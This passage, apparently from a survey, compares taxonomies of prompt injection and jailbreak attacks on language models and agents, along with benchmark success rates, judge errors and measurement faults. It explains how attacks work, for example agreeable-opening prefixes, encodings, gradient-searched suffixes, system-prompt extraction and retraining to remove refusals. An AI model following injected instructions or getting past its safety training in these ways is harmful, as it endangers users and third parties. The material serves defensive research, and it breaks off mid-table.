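Another approach classifies attacks by who or what they damage, regardless of technique. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme of this kind, which dates from 2023. It sorts attacks first by target (the user, the model or a third party) and then by three properties that information security has long aimed to protect: confidentiality (only authorised people can see information), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (people can use the service when they need it).

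| Target | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Eavesdropping | Altering prompts or answers on the way | Blocking prompts or answers; causing uselessly long answers |
| Model | Copying the model; finding out what was in its training data | Prompt injection | Requests that take excessive computation |
| Third party | Malicious text or code can damage any of the three | Same | Same |

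The scheme covers only attacks made through prompts and answers, not direct changes to the model. It also lists data poisoning as an attack on the model. In data poisoning, someone feeds misleading conversations to a service that trains on its users' chats.

The table has no separate category for jailbreaking. A fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot to write phishing emails attacks a third party, and Derner and colleagues treat the jailbreak as a technique the fraudster may use. A user who tricks a model into revealing protected information attacks the model's confidentiality. This is reasonable in a scheme that sorts attacks by damage, but one of the examples doesn't follow that rule. The researchers used role-play to make ChatGPT reveal personal information about a politician, and they classify this as prompt injection, an attack on the model's integrity, even though the politician is a third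 party and the damage is to confidentiality.

Indirect injection is the hardest to classify. The victim is usually the user, but Derner and colleagues' category of attacks on users covers only cases where someone breaks into the exchange between user and model or sets up a fraudulent service. An attack through hidden instructions on a web page requires neither, because the assistant fetches the page itself. The closest category is prompt injection, which the scheme lists as an attack on the model, so the classification omits the victim. A separate field for how the hostile text reached the model would solve this.

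### How PIAtlas divides prompt injection

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026) sorts prompt injections by how attackers write them, and leaves out who delivers the text, what it is meant to make the model do and how the attacker found it.

In this classification, a jailbreak is defined by its goal, getting content that the model's safety training teaches it to refuse. An injection is defined by its mechanism, overriding the instructions of an application or user. Neither category contains the other. Making a translation tool write code breaks only the application's rules, so it is an injection but not a jailbreak. Using a sentimental story to get a forbidden answer from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection.

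Both definitions fit into a ranking that the two researchers compiled from AI companies' documents. The model developer's absolute rules come first, followed by the system prompts of the platform and the application, and then the user's message. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. Jailbreaks try to make the model break the developer's absolute rules, while injections try to make it follow a lower-ranked source over the system prompts or the user's message.

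Damianakis and Psounis derived their categories by imagining an attacker whose request is fixed and asking what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. Their six answers became the classes of their taxonomy, and these classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark attacks | Share of competition attacks |
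|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text appears to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a safeguard can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | 8% | 12% |

The shares come from a collection of 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 of them, assigning as many classes as applied. Of these, 4,663 are templates from 13 benchmarks, and 4,000 come from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. On a sample of 300, the model's labels agreed closely with those Damianakis assigned without seeing them. This supports the labelling,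 but Damianakis was the only human labeller and also designed the categories, so it can't show whether other people would apply them in the same way.

The median benchmark attack combines two of the six classes, and 77% use one or two. The agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to test defences cover only two to four classes, so a good score on one of these benchmarks is little evidence of protection against the classes it omits.

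Damianakis and Psounis also conclude that attackers who face a live defence prefer the classes that are underrepresented in benchmarks. The evidence is convincing for obfuscation and structural spoofing but weaker for social engineering, because one benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and contains no social engineering. Without ASB, the share for social engineering would be about 52%, much closer to the competition's 67%, while obfuscation would rise only to about 9%. The competition figures also mostly reflect failed attempts, since only about 2% of distinct competition submissions in the collection succeeded.

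To test whether six classes are enough, the researchers examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 to at least one class and judged that the rest concerned other things, such as delivery or goals. None required a seventh class. They also analysed 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none involved more than three classes. In many of these incidents, however, the decisive trick was in the delivery, such as hiding text from human readers, and PIAtlas deliberately leaves delivery out.

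The six classes can't separate injections from jailbreaks, because both use many of the same techniques. Assigning the model a role, for instance, is an injection technique that came from jailbreak research. The same text may be an injection in an application with a system prompt but only a jailbreak in a model without one, so a classifier can't always distinguish the two from the text alone.

### Jailbreaks inside agents

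In September 2026, Mia and colleagues drew the boundary around jailbreaks differently, by separating how an attack enters, such as through a user's prompt or a retrieved document, from what it aims to achieve. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy of the model or agent. A web page that makes a shopping assistant buy something its safety policy forbids would count, but one that makes it choose a different brand would not. Under this definition, a third party can carry out a jailbreak without the user's knowledge.

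Their definition also covers what an agent plans, stores in memory and does with tools, so an agent may have been jailbroken even if the user sees a refusal. The researchers kept 116 of 271 candidate attacks and 63 of 88 candidate defences after screening. They group black-box attacks by the part of the agent targeted, such as planning, memory or communication with other agents, but white-box attacks by optimisation method. The list of attacks also includes AgentHarm, a benchmark.

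The experiments support looking beyond the final answer. On harmful tasks from AgentHarm, an attack on the planning of an agent built on a small Llama model raised the share of unsafe plans from 26.0% to 91.5%, while harmful final answers fell slightly, from 13.5% to 11.5%. When the researchers had the model check its own answers, harmful final answers dropped to zero, but 93.6% of the plans were still unsafe. With the same check, an attack on the agent's memory produced no harmful final answers, but 95.7% of the memory was unsafe.

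These figures come from small models and an automated judge. The percentages for final answers are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, which would make the fall from 13.5% to 11.5% a difference of one task. An unsafe plan harms nobody until the agent acts on it, which is a reason to record harmful outputs and harmful actions separately. Still, the gap between plans and answers is too large to be due to chance, and a test that covered only the answers would not have detected it.

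The study also shows how much a defence's performance can depend on its setup. Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier, stopped every attack but also blocked all 250 harmless prompts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it had let most attacks through.

### Four borderline cases

| Case | By the parties involved | PIAtlas | Mia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user plants instructions in a file for their own agent | Jailbreak, if they defeat a safeguard | Injection, if they override the application's instructions | Jailbreak, if they bypass a safety policy |
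| A web page makes an assistant produce prohibited text | Indirect injection | Injection | Jailbreak |
| A user extracts a hidden system prompt | Direct injection | Injection | Jailbreak only if a safety policy protects the prompt |
| Someone retrains an open-weight model to remove refusals | Neither | Neither | White-box jailbreak |

When a user puts instructions in their own file, the text reaches the agent as an indirect injection would, but no third party wrote it. PIAtlas is ambiguous about this case. Its formal definition makes any attack through a document indirect, but its description of attackers reserves indirect injection for outsiders. Who wrote the text seems more important than how it reached the agent, because the user is responsible whether they type the instructions or put them in a file. If the instructions are meant to defeat a safeguard, the user is jailbreaking the agent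 through a file.

Instructions in files are often not attacks. A student might leave a note in a folder telling an agent how to format references. An agent that ignores all instructions in files would ignore this one too, which is a failure similar to over-refusal. If the student shares the folder and the note makes a classmate's agent do something the classmate didn't want, the same text becomes an indirect injection.

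When an attacker's instructions on a web page get a model to produce prohibited text, the case involves both injection and jailbreaking, so a record with only one label is incomplete. *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats the two as successive steps. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's input, and jailbreaking then removes the restriction that would have stopped the model from following them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) separates the two by their objectives but also observes that they often compound.

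The label matters to the user because the prohibited text appears in their account, and a provider that sees only a successful jailbreak may blame them for it. The same two fields that separate a model's user from the person seeking harm would show that the user asked for an innocent summary and the page's author wanted the prohibited text.

Mozes and colleagues classify extracting a hidden system prompt as "prompt leaking", one of their two types of prompt injection. Zhang and Ippolito, whose study they review, extracted system prompts from three models with success rates above 60%. They checked the extracted prompts against the real ones, which is necessary because a model can invent a plausible fake.

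Derner and colleagues would probably call getting a model to reveal its system prompt an attack on the model's confidentiality. They distinguish information the model has been told to withhold from information that is sensitive but unprotected. If the system prompt contains no instruction to keep it secret, a user who simply asks for it hasn't overridden anything, so there is no injection, even though the application's developer may be unhappy with the result. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list has a separate entry for "hidden context exposure", a name that describes the damage but not how it happened.

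Retraining an open-weight model involves no hostile prompt, so it can't be a prompt injection. PIAtlas classifies only text, and Derner and colleagues exclude direct changes to a model. Mia and colleagues list a method that removes refusals from a model's internals among white-box jailbreaks, and retraining would presumably go there too. This fits their focus on bypassing a safety policy, but it groups prompt-based attacks with changes to the model. The two need different defences, since a filter doesn't stop someone who runs their own copy.

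Retraining also permanently changes a copy of the model, whereas a jailbreak normally has to work again in each new conversation. If the person who retrained the model publishes that copy, anyone who downloads it can make harmful requests without a jailbreak or an injection.

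## How jailbreak techniques are sorted, and whether the categories predict success

Researchers who sort jailbreak techniques have to decide which feature of an attack to compare. They mostly use five.

| Basis | Usual classes |
|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Black-box; gray-box; white-box |
| Point of intervention | One message; a whole conversation; the system prompt; the model's answer; the weights |
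| Surface form of the input | Encoding or translation; substitution; decomposition; framing; unreadable strings |
| Failure exploited | Competing objectives; mismatched generalisation; lack of robustness |
| How the attacker found it | By hand; by varying templates; with another language model; by automated search |

Who can carry out an attack depends on the access it requires. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 attacks. Of these, 28 need only black-box access, although three of the 28 also use a substitute model that the attacker can inspect.

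Most attacks work through the user's message. Others spread the attempt over several turns so that no single message looks alarming, or they alter the system prompt, the answer as the model generates it, or the weights. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) note that companies hosting a model hide its system prompt and restrict users from writing part of its answer. Someone running an open-weight model controls both, as well as the weights.

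A jailbreak's surface form is what a reader or a filter would notice. Encoding attacks put a request into a cipher or a programming task, and translation puts it into another language. Substitution replaces telltale words, and decomposition splits the request into parts that look harmless. Framing adds a story, a role or a professional purpose to the request. Some attacks add strings that look like noise.

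People wrote many early jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Attackers can now also use programs that vary existing templates, a second language model that proposes and revises attempts, or a search algorithm guided by the target model's gradients or word probabilities.

The failure a jailbreak exploits is the hardest of the five to establish, because it lies in the model, not in the attack. It also matters most to developers, since a lasting fix has to address it.

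### Why safety training leaves openings

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that the two failures mentioned earlier explain jailbreaks, and researchers still use this explanation. Both failures result from how developers train chat models.

The first category is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request that the model can't refuse without going strongly against the first two. One class of attack asks the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the most likely continuation is the harmful answer. Another class sets style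 rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the part of each attack that should matter if it is correct. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. When they reversed the style rules, it complied with none of the harmful requests in the dataset. This is better evidence than most labels in this literature have, because it shows which part of the attack makes it succeed.

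The second failure is mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples than general training, so a model can learn to follow instructions in forms where it never learned to refuse. Requests in an unusual encoding are the standard example, but rare languages and odd output formats can have the same effect. In the tests on encoding, disguising the request mattered more than disguising the answer, and doing both worked best. Wei and colleagues could only infer that safety training had left out encoded requests, because they could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they attacked.

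More varied safety training should reduce mismatched generalisation, but it can't remove a conflict between training objectives. Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger won't help with the conflict and may widen the mismatch, because larger models learn to read more kinds of input. They conclude that a safeguard needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a small filter will pass on messages that it can't decode but the model can.

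The researchers then used the two failures to design new attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. These attacks succeeded on all 32 requests taken from the developers' own red teaming, and on over 96% of all requests evaluated. The researchers did not look at a second set of 317 requests until they had collected their data, so they could not have tuned the attacks to it. The categories therefore had some predictive value, since attacks based on them worked better than the jailbreaks then in circulation. But the researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate, and the models date from early 2023.

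Newer work still builds on *Jailbroken*. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists one at a time. A successful combination fits the theory but doesn't rule out competing objectives as the explanation, because a combined attack may also put more pressure on the model to comply.

### A taxonomy drawn from the training data

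Peláez-González and colleagues represent the two failures as regions in a space of answers, and add a third. They imagine scoring every possible answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness, then ask which answers the preference data from refusal training covers.

| Weakness | Where it lies on the map |
|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Where answers are both helpful and harmful |
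| Mismatched generalisation | Where general training reached but the preference data did not |
| Lack of robustness | Where the preference data covers harmful content too thinly, so that small changes in wording defeat the refusal |

Attacks that use two or more of these weaknesses go into a fourth category, mixed attacks. The journal version by Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) has the same four categories.

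Peláez-González and colleagues divide mismatched generalisation into attacks on the input and attacks on the output, which helps in choosing defences. A filter can screen an unusual request before the model answers, but at that stage it can do little about a user who writes the beginning of the model's answer. The company has to prevent users from doing this, which is impossible with an open-weight model.

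This division also separates two very similar attacks. Asking a model to begin its answer agreeably counts as competing objectives in *Jailbroken*, while writing the same opening directly into the answer counts as mismatched generalisation on the map. Both attacks rely on the model's tendency to continue a text the way it began, and they differ mainly in where the attacker intervenes.

Mismatched generalisation and lack of robustness differ in degree, since the first means that training gave no coverage and the second that it gave thin coverage. Nobody outside the company can measure the coverage of a commercial model's training. In practice, the lack of robustness category mostly contains attacks found by automated search. PAIR and TAP, for example, both use a second language model to write and revise attempts. Peláez-González and colleagues put PAIR under competing objectives and TAP under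 lack of robustness, while Xu and colleagues put both under attacks based on language models. A taxonomy that separates PAIR and TAP by type of failure would need evidence that they succeed for different reasons.

The model's activations may provide such evidence. Xu and colleagues compared activations for successful prompts from different attacks and found that each attack's prompts formed their own cluster in an early layer. They did not report whether attacks of the same type had neighbouring clusters, which would have directly tested their categories.

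### One label or several

Xu and colleagues give each attack a single label for its dominant mechanism.

| Type | What defines it | Basis | Attacks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob | Search guided by probabilities, scores or gradients | Access and how found | 9 |
| Strategy | Human-designed framing or persuasion | Surface form | 8 |
| LLM | Another language model writes the attempts | How found | 6 |
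| Multi-round | Steering over several turns | Point of intervention | 5 |
| Flaw | A weakness of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages | Failure exploited | 3 |
| Shuffle | Reordering or disturbing the text | Surface form | 2 |
| Template | Variations on ready-made prompts | How found | 1 |

This list uses all five bases, so overlap is hard to avoid. For example, an attack in which a second language model writes out a human-designed strategy and delivers it over several turns fits three types. Giving each attack a single label does make the attacks easy to count, and 23 of the 34 fall under three of the types.

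Hong and colleagues assign attacks multiple labels from two separate taxonomies. The first sorts techniques by access to the model and then into 22 subcategories, such as encoding, decomposition, gradual escalation over a conversation and malicious retraining. The second lists nine kinds of weakness in the model, including overreliance on the user's instructions and susceptibility to role-play. The 2023 scheme of threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities did not separate techniques from weaknesses in this way.

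The taxonomies of techniques and weaknesses aren't fully separate, because the first has a branch for exploiting weaknesses. Of the 16 black-box attacks in the experiment, 11 carry the same label from that branch. In the taxonomy of weaknesses, half of the 20 attacks are labeled "conditional compliance", meaning that the model gives unsafe answers only under certain conditions, which is true of nearly every jailbreak. Success rates for attacks with this label ranged from 8% to 85% on the open-weight models tested. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels alone don't establish causes.

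ReNeLLM is useful for comparing the schemes because it has two stages. A language model first rewrites a harmful request, for instance by paraphrasing it or changing the word order, and the attack then places the result in an ordinary-looking task or scenario.

| Scheme | How it classifies ReNeLLM |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Strategy |
| Hong and colleagues, techniques | Intent concealment; generation by a language model |
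| Hong and colleagues, weaknesses | Susceptibility to hypothetical scenarios; contextual ambiguity |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Mixed: competing objectives and lack of robustness |

The single label leaves out the rewriting stage, while the multiple labels include both stages but don't show which matters more. Finding that out would require testing each stage on its own, much as Wei and colleagues did with their attacks.

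Researchers can differ even on how many turns an attack takes. Xu and colleagues classify DeepInception, which asks for stories nested inside one another, as a multi-round attack, but Hong and colleagues ran it as one fixed message and labelled it intent concealment.

### Categories from collected prompts and from cyberattacks

Some researchers base their categories on jailbreaks that people have written instead of the methods in papers. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) review several of these schemes. Yu and colleagues sorted 448 handcrafted prompts into styles such as disguised intent, role play and structured response. Shen and colleagues analysed about 6,000 prompts found in the wild and tested 13 scenarios that providers' policies forbid. The WildTeaming project grouped 5,700 real jailbreaks by tactic.

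These schemes are a better guide to what ordinary users try. They tend to miss attacks that require gradients or changes to the weights, since people don't usually post those as text to copy. They also miss techniques that skilled attackers don't share.

Hossain and colleagues object that such schemes sort by form and leave out what the attacker wants. They classify requests by 14 types of cyberattack, including malware, phishing and privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than one should have). They combined 125 harmful requests with 912 tactics to produce 114,000 prompts, and used votes from six language models to categorize each original request.

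All 912 versions of a request have the same category, so the scheme sorts harms rather than techniques. For example, a phishing request is still classed as phishing if it is written in a cipher or as a story. The scheme could therefore be used alongside a taxonomy of techniques, and Hossain and colleagues use it to rank the tactics separately for each type of cyberattack. But they rank them by scoring how closely each prompt resembles the original request and how harmful a classifier rates it, without using a target model's answers. Each category also has only about nine requests on average, because the 125 requests are divided among 14 categories.

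### Does the category predict success?

If categories predicted success, a developer could test one attack from each category and draw conclusions about the others in it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Hong and colleagues' experiment on nine defences, which ran 20 attacks on 11 models, with and without the defences. The combinations that the access rules allow produced 166,200 outputs, and three automated judges scored each one.

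The researchers chose the 100 harmful requests from a pool of 300, taking the 50 that models had answered most readily in a preliminary test and the 50 they had answered least readily. Because the sample wasn't random, the success rates describe this set, not harmful requests in general. They also don't cover attacks over several turns.

To compare categories, Hong and colleagues had to place each attack in one group, although they prefer to give an attack several labels. On the six hosted models with defences in place, attacks that transform or obscure the request succeeded 14.0% of the time. The rate was 11.8% for attacks that use a language model to search for or refine a prompt, and 9.6% for attacks that split the request or conceal its intent.

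This ranking depends on individual attacks. If CodeChameleon, which presents the request as a decoding task in code, is excluded, the first group goes from leading the second by 2.3 points to trailing it by 1.7. On the five open-weight models, attacks that use a language model lead by 3.9 points, but they trail by 2.0 without GPTFuzzer, which mutates templates.

The group averages also depend on how the researchers classify composite attacks. They group ReNeLLM with attacks that use a language model, but they also label it as concealing intent. Moving it to the group for splitting and concealment would close a gap of about two points between the two groups' averages on hosted models, leaving both at about 10.7%.

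Success rates differ much more within groups than between them. Without defences, CodeChameleon succeeded on 56.3% of requests to the hosted models, while a translation attack from the same group succeeded on 9.0%. Results can also vary widely for a single attack. ABJAttack uses a second language model to build a role description, and its success rate against one target ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which of four models built the description. Two of the four sometimes refused to do so.

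More access doesn't guarantee more success either. On the open-weight models, the four white-box attacks succeeded 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 36.8% for the 16 black-box attacks. Without the best one, the white-box average falls to 32.3%. Access predicts effort better than it predicts success, since the white-box attacks used about 59 queries per request and no black-box group averaged more than four.

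### When a failed attack is a failed task

A harmless answer may mean that a model's safeguards worked or that the model couldn't carry out the disguised request. Hong and colleagues distinguished these cases by comparing each answer under attack with the same model's answer to the plain request. The table covers the 16 black-box attacks, without defences.

| | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
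|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Harmful only after the attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful only before the attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answers under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The last row is the first plus the second minus the third, apart from rounding. Attacks produced new harmful answers at about the same rate in both groups, although the last row alone makes the open-weight models look easier to jailbreak. Attacks raised the overall rate by 16 points on the hosted models and by less than one point on the open-weight models, so someone who looked only at the increase would think the open-weight models were almost immune.

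Many of the models that seemed immune answered harmful requests when asked plainly, but failed to interpret them when an attack disguised them. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests and 24.8% of those that used an attack. In one case it wrote a plan for a fraudulent charity when asked directly, but returned nothing when the same request came inside a programming task.

The categories were predictive in this respect. Attacks that transform a request turned 24.1% of the open-weight models' answers from harmful to harmless, compared with 4.7% for the hosted models. For attacks that split or conceal a request, the figures were 21.4% and about 4%. In both groups of attacks, the difference between open-weight and hosted models remained when the researchers left out any single attack, and under two different judges.

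This fits the idea of mismatched generalisation. An encoding attack works only if the model can decode the request but doesn't recognise it as one to refuse. The open-weight models in the test had about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and models of that size often fail to decode such requests. These attacks could therefore succeed more often against a more capable successor with the same safety training, so a low attack success rate on a small model is weak evidence that a larger one will be safe.

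### The judge may see the wrong question

Transformed requests also create a problem for judges. Some judges read an answer together with a text stating the behaviour the attacker wanted. After a jailbreak, that text could be either the original request or the disguised prompt.

Hong and colleagues gave the same judge the same ABJAttack outputs twice, changing only the prompt shown with them. The judge marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful when it saw the disguised prompt, and 3% to 18% when it saw the original request. A judge that read only the answers gave figures between 27% and 61%. The disguised prompt probably makes a harmless analysis seem harmful, while the original request makes the judge overlook harmful answers that respond to a reworded version of the request. Nobody checked these labels against human judgements, so it isn't clear which figure is closest to the truth.

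This error distorts comparisons between categories more than an overly strict judge does. The judge receives nearly the same text either way if an attack leaves the request readable, but not if the attack rewrites it. The choice of text can therefore raise or lower one category's score without changing another's.

Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about which prompt the judge reads with the answer. They first say it reads the original request, and explain that the disguised prompt is unsuitable. Their later definition of attack success rate uses the disguised prompt. This may only be a slip in notation, but readers need to know which version produced the results.

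### What the Security Cube adds

In the second large experiment, Xu and colleagues use a framework called Security Cube to measure 13 attacks on ten models by success, cost, consistency and how well they carry over between models. They conclude that strategy-based and multi-round attacks combine high success with broad reach, naming ReNeLLM, ActorBreaker and LLM-Adaptive.

Little evidence supports this conclusion about types. LLM-Adaptive belongs to neither type, since their table lists it under logprob. ActorBreaker is the only multi-round attack they tested. The four strategy attacks' average success rates range from 25.6% to 66.6%, and the weakest ranks second to last among all 13 attacks.

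The ranking is also as fragile as the one from the first experiment. Strategy attacks average 48.9% and LLM attacks 45.2%. Removing ReNeLLM from the strategy group lowers that group's average to 42.9%, and counting it as an LLM attack, as Hong and colleagues did, raises the LLM average to 52.3%.

Seven attacks appear in both experiments. The table gives their average success without added defences.

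| Attack | Type in Xu and colleagues | Hong and colleagues, hosted | Hong and colleagues, open-weight | Xu and colleagues, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Strategy | 32.2% | 27.5% | 66.6% |
| CodeAttack | Strategy | 39.2% | 38.4% | 54.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | Template | 43.0% | 84.6% | 52.2% |
| PAIR | LLM | 10.0% | 27.4% | 50.2% |
| PAP (persuasion) | Strategy | 6.2% | 14.0% | 48.6% |
| FlipAttack | Shuffle | 33.8% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
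| DrAttack | Strategy | 17.2% | 20.0% | 25.6% |

The experiments used different models, requests and settings, so the scores should differ somewhat, but the ranking of the techniques also changes. Persuasion scores higher than FlipAttack in one experiment and far lower in the other. PAIR may have scored low because Hong and colleagues logged an average of only one query per request. PAIR normally improves a prompt over many attempts, so their version may hardly have revised anything.

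The target model matters at least as much as the type of attack. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the ten models in Security Cube and at most 5% on the other four. Its average of 57.7% describes none of them. Xu and colleagues have a measure for this, the concentration index, which adds up the squares of each model's share of an attack's success:

Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

Here αᵢ is the success rate on model i. With ten models, an attack that works equally well on all of them scores 0.10, and one that works on only one scores 1. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, about the same as an attack that works equally well on six models and fails on the other four. ActorBreaker has a similar average success rate but scores 0.11, because it worked to some extent on every model.

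Newer models generally resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini and 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 59.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the rate was 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, which, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is from 2025. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReNeLLM still worked 79.5% of the time, while GPTFuzzer worked 1%.

Security Cube measured stability by running each attack ten times on each of 12 questions and reporting how much the results varied. The measure is easy to misread because an attack that fails every time scores 0, which counts as perfectly stable. ReNeLLM's average of 0.44 makes it the least stable of the 13 attacks, but it could only get such a score by succeeding on some attempts at every question. An attacker who can try again may prefer it to an attack that always fails on half of the questions.

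An attack's type does predict fairly well how many tokens (words or word fragments) it uses. Against one Llama model, the four strategy attacks used between about 900 and 14,000 tokens, while the two LLM attacks used 57,000 and 74,000. LLM attacks have another model write and revise attempts, which takes a lot of text.

### How common measurement faults are

Many other studies have problems like these. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine types of fault in 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then resolved their disagreements. Every paper had at least one fault, and the papers' authors discussed only 15.7% of the faults found.

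| Fault | Papers affected | Why it matters for attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Not identifying the exact model version | 62 (86%) | Others can't repeat the test |
| Test data may be in the training data | 47 (65%) | A model may have learned to refuse those particular requests |
| Generalising from one model to others | 34 (47%) | Success on a small model may not carry over |
| Cutting off long inputs | 24 (33%) | Part of an attack may never reach the model |
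| Using one fixed or vague prompt | 23 (32%) | Results may depend on its wording |
| Relying on irrelevant patterns | 22 (31%) | A classifier may detect a style instead of harm |
| Unchecked labels from a language model | 15 (21%) | The judge's errors become results |

The counts include papers that the reviewers thought were partly or probably affected. The other two faults concern training on unverified web data and on text written by language models.

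Only 38 of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models themselves, and the rest use the models for tasks such as finding bugs, so these rates are not specific to jailbreak papers. Some of the faults are hard to avoid because companies rarely disclose their training data. A fault means a result could be wrong, but the result may still be correct.

Evertz and colleagues also measured how much the most common fault can affect results. They hid a secret key in a model's system prompt and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, spread over 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. For open-weight models, the result also depended on quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Two copies of CodeLlama with the same level of precision but from different suppliers had attack success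 rates of 15.5% and 58.2%.

Xu and colleagues list GPT-3.5 Turbo in their results without giving its version. Its two versions differ by 11.5 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the three main attack groups in Hong and colleagues' comparison on hosted models.

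## One grid for attacks, targets and defences

Separate lists of techniques, targets and defences make it hard to see how the three combine. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) classify attacks in a single grid by what the attacker is after and which layer of defence the attack gets past. They then use the grid to check which attacks the standard tests cover.

The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 papers from a public database of research on attacks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the specific attacks that each paper introduces or cites, which produced 6,366 mentions. Merging mentions of the same attack left 2,521 groups. Gemini then matched nearly all of these groups to 507 attack types that the researchers had listed. The researchers dropped 161 groups that matched no type, most of which weren't attacks or fell outside the study's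 scope.

Of the 507 types, 106 appear in no paper in the collection. The researchers added them from other security literature or by working out what an attacker might try, such as hiding instructions in a calendar invitation.

### What the attacker is after

The grid's four rows come from STRIDE, a checklist software designers use to work out how someone might attack a system. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying one's actions), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have).

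| Row | STRIDE threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | Tampering | A model writes malware for the attacker |
| System hijacking | Elevation of privilege | An agent runs code for the attacker |
| Information exfiltration | Information disclosure | A model reveals its system prompt |
| Service disruption | Denial of service | A model wastes computing power on needless reasoning |

Tampering only loosely describes safety bypass, since a jailbreak normally alters neither data nor code. Iyer and colleagues leave out repudiation and spoofing because they think neither applies to attacks on a finished model. Spoofing does seem to apply, since many of the prompt injections in the PIAtlas study disguised where the text came from. It still makes sense to leave it out of the rows, because posing as a trusted source is usually a means to one of the other goals.

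An attack belongs in the first row, safety bypass, if it succeeds as soon as the model produces harmful text. It belongs in the second row, system hijacking, if the model has to do something, such as call a tool or write a file. Malware that appears in a chat window is therefore a safety bypass, while the same malware is system hijacking if an agent runs it. The distinction is practical, because a content filter can stop harmful text, but stopping a harmful action requires limits on what the agent can access.

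### Which defence the attack gets past

Iyer and colleagues define each of the six columns by an ideal defence that would make the attack fail.

| Column | What would stop the attack |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always gives priority to the higher-ranking instruction |
| Persuasion and deception | Safety training that withstands social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that can decode any disguised text |
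| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work as well on images and sound as on text |
| Indirect injection | A model that always distinguishes outside data from its developer's and user's instructions |
| Model internals | Protections built into the model's architecture |

This helps developers, because a column full of successful attacks shows which defence needs work. But the columns overlap. A model that ranked every instruction correctly would give no authority to a command on a web page, so the first defence would also stop many attacks in the fifth column.

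The columns also mostly record an assumption about why an attack works. The researchers assigned 333 of the 507 types to columns by their place in the researchers' own taxonomy, and the other 174 individually. Neither method tests which defence failed. Wei and colleagues did test this, by changing one part of an attack at a time.

The taxonomy and the grid classify one well-known attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), differently. GCG, a method by Zou and colleagues, searches for a meaningless-looking string to add to a harmful request. The taxonomy lists it as one of 77 methods of generating attacks. The grid classifies it by the string it produces, under safety bypass and obfuscation. Iyer and colleagues also treat the method and the string as separate attack groups, so that a paper about one doesn't count as a paper about the other.

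Separating the search from its product is sensible, since the same search could produce a jailbreak or an injection. The choice of column is less convincing, because GCG leaves the harmful request in plain words and the model has no disguised text to decode. The string it produces mainly defeats the model's refusal training, which none of the six columns clearly covers.

### Most types, few tests

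The grid below gives the number of attack types in each cell. Letters mark the cells that three major benchmarks cover: HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A).

| | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 | 377 |
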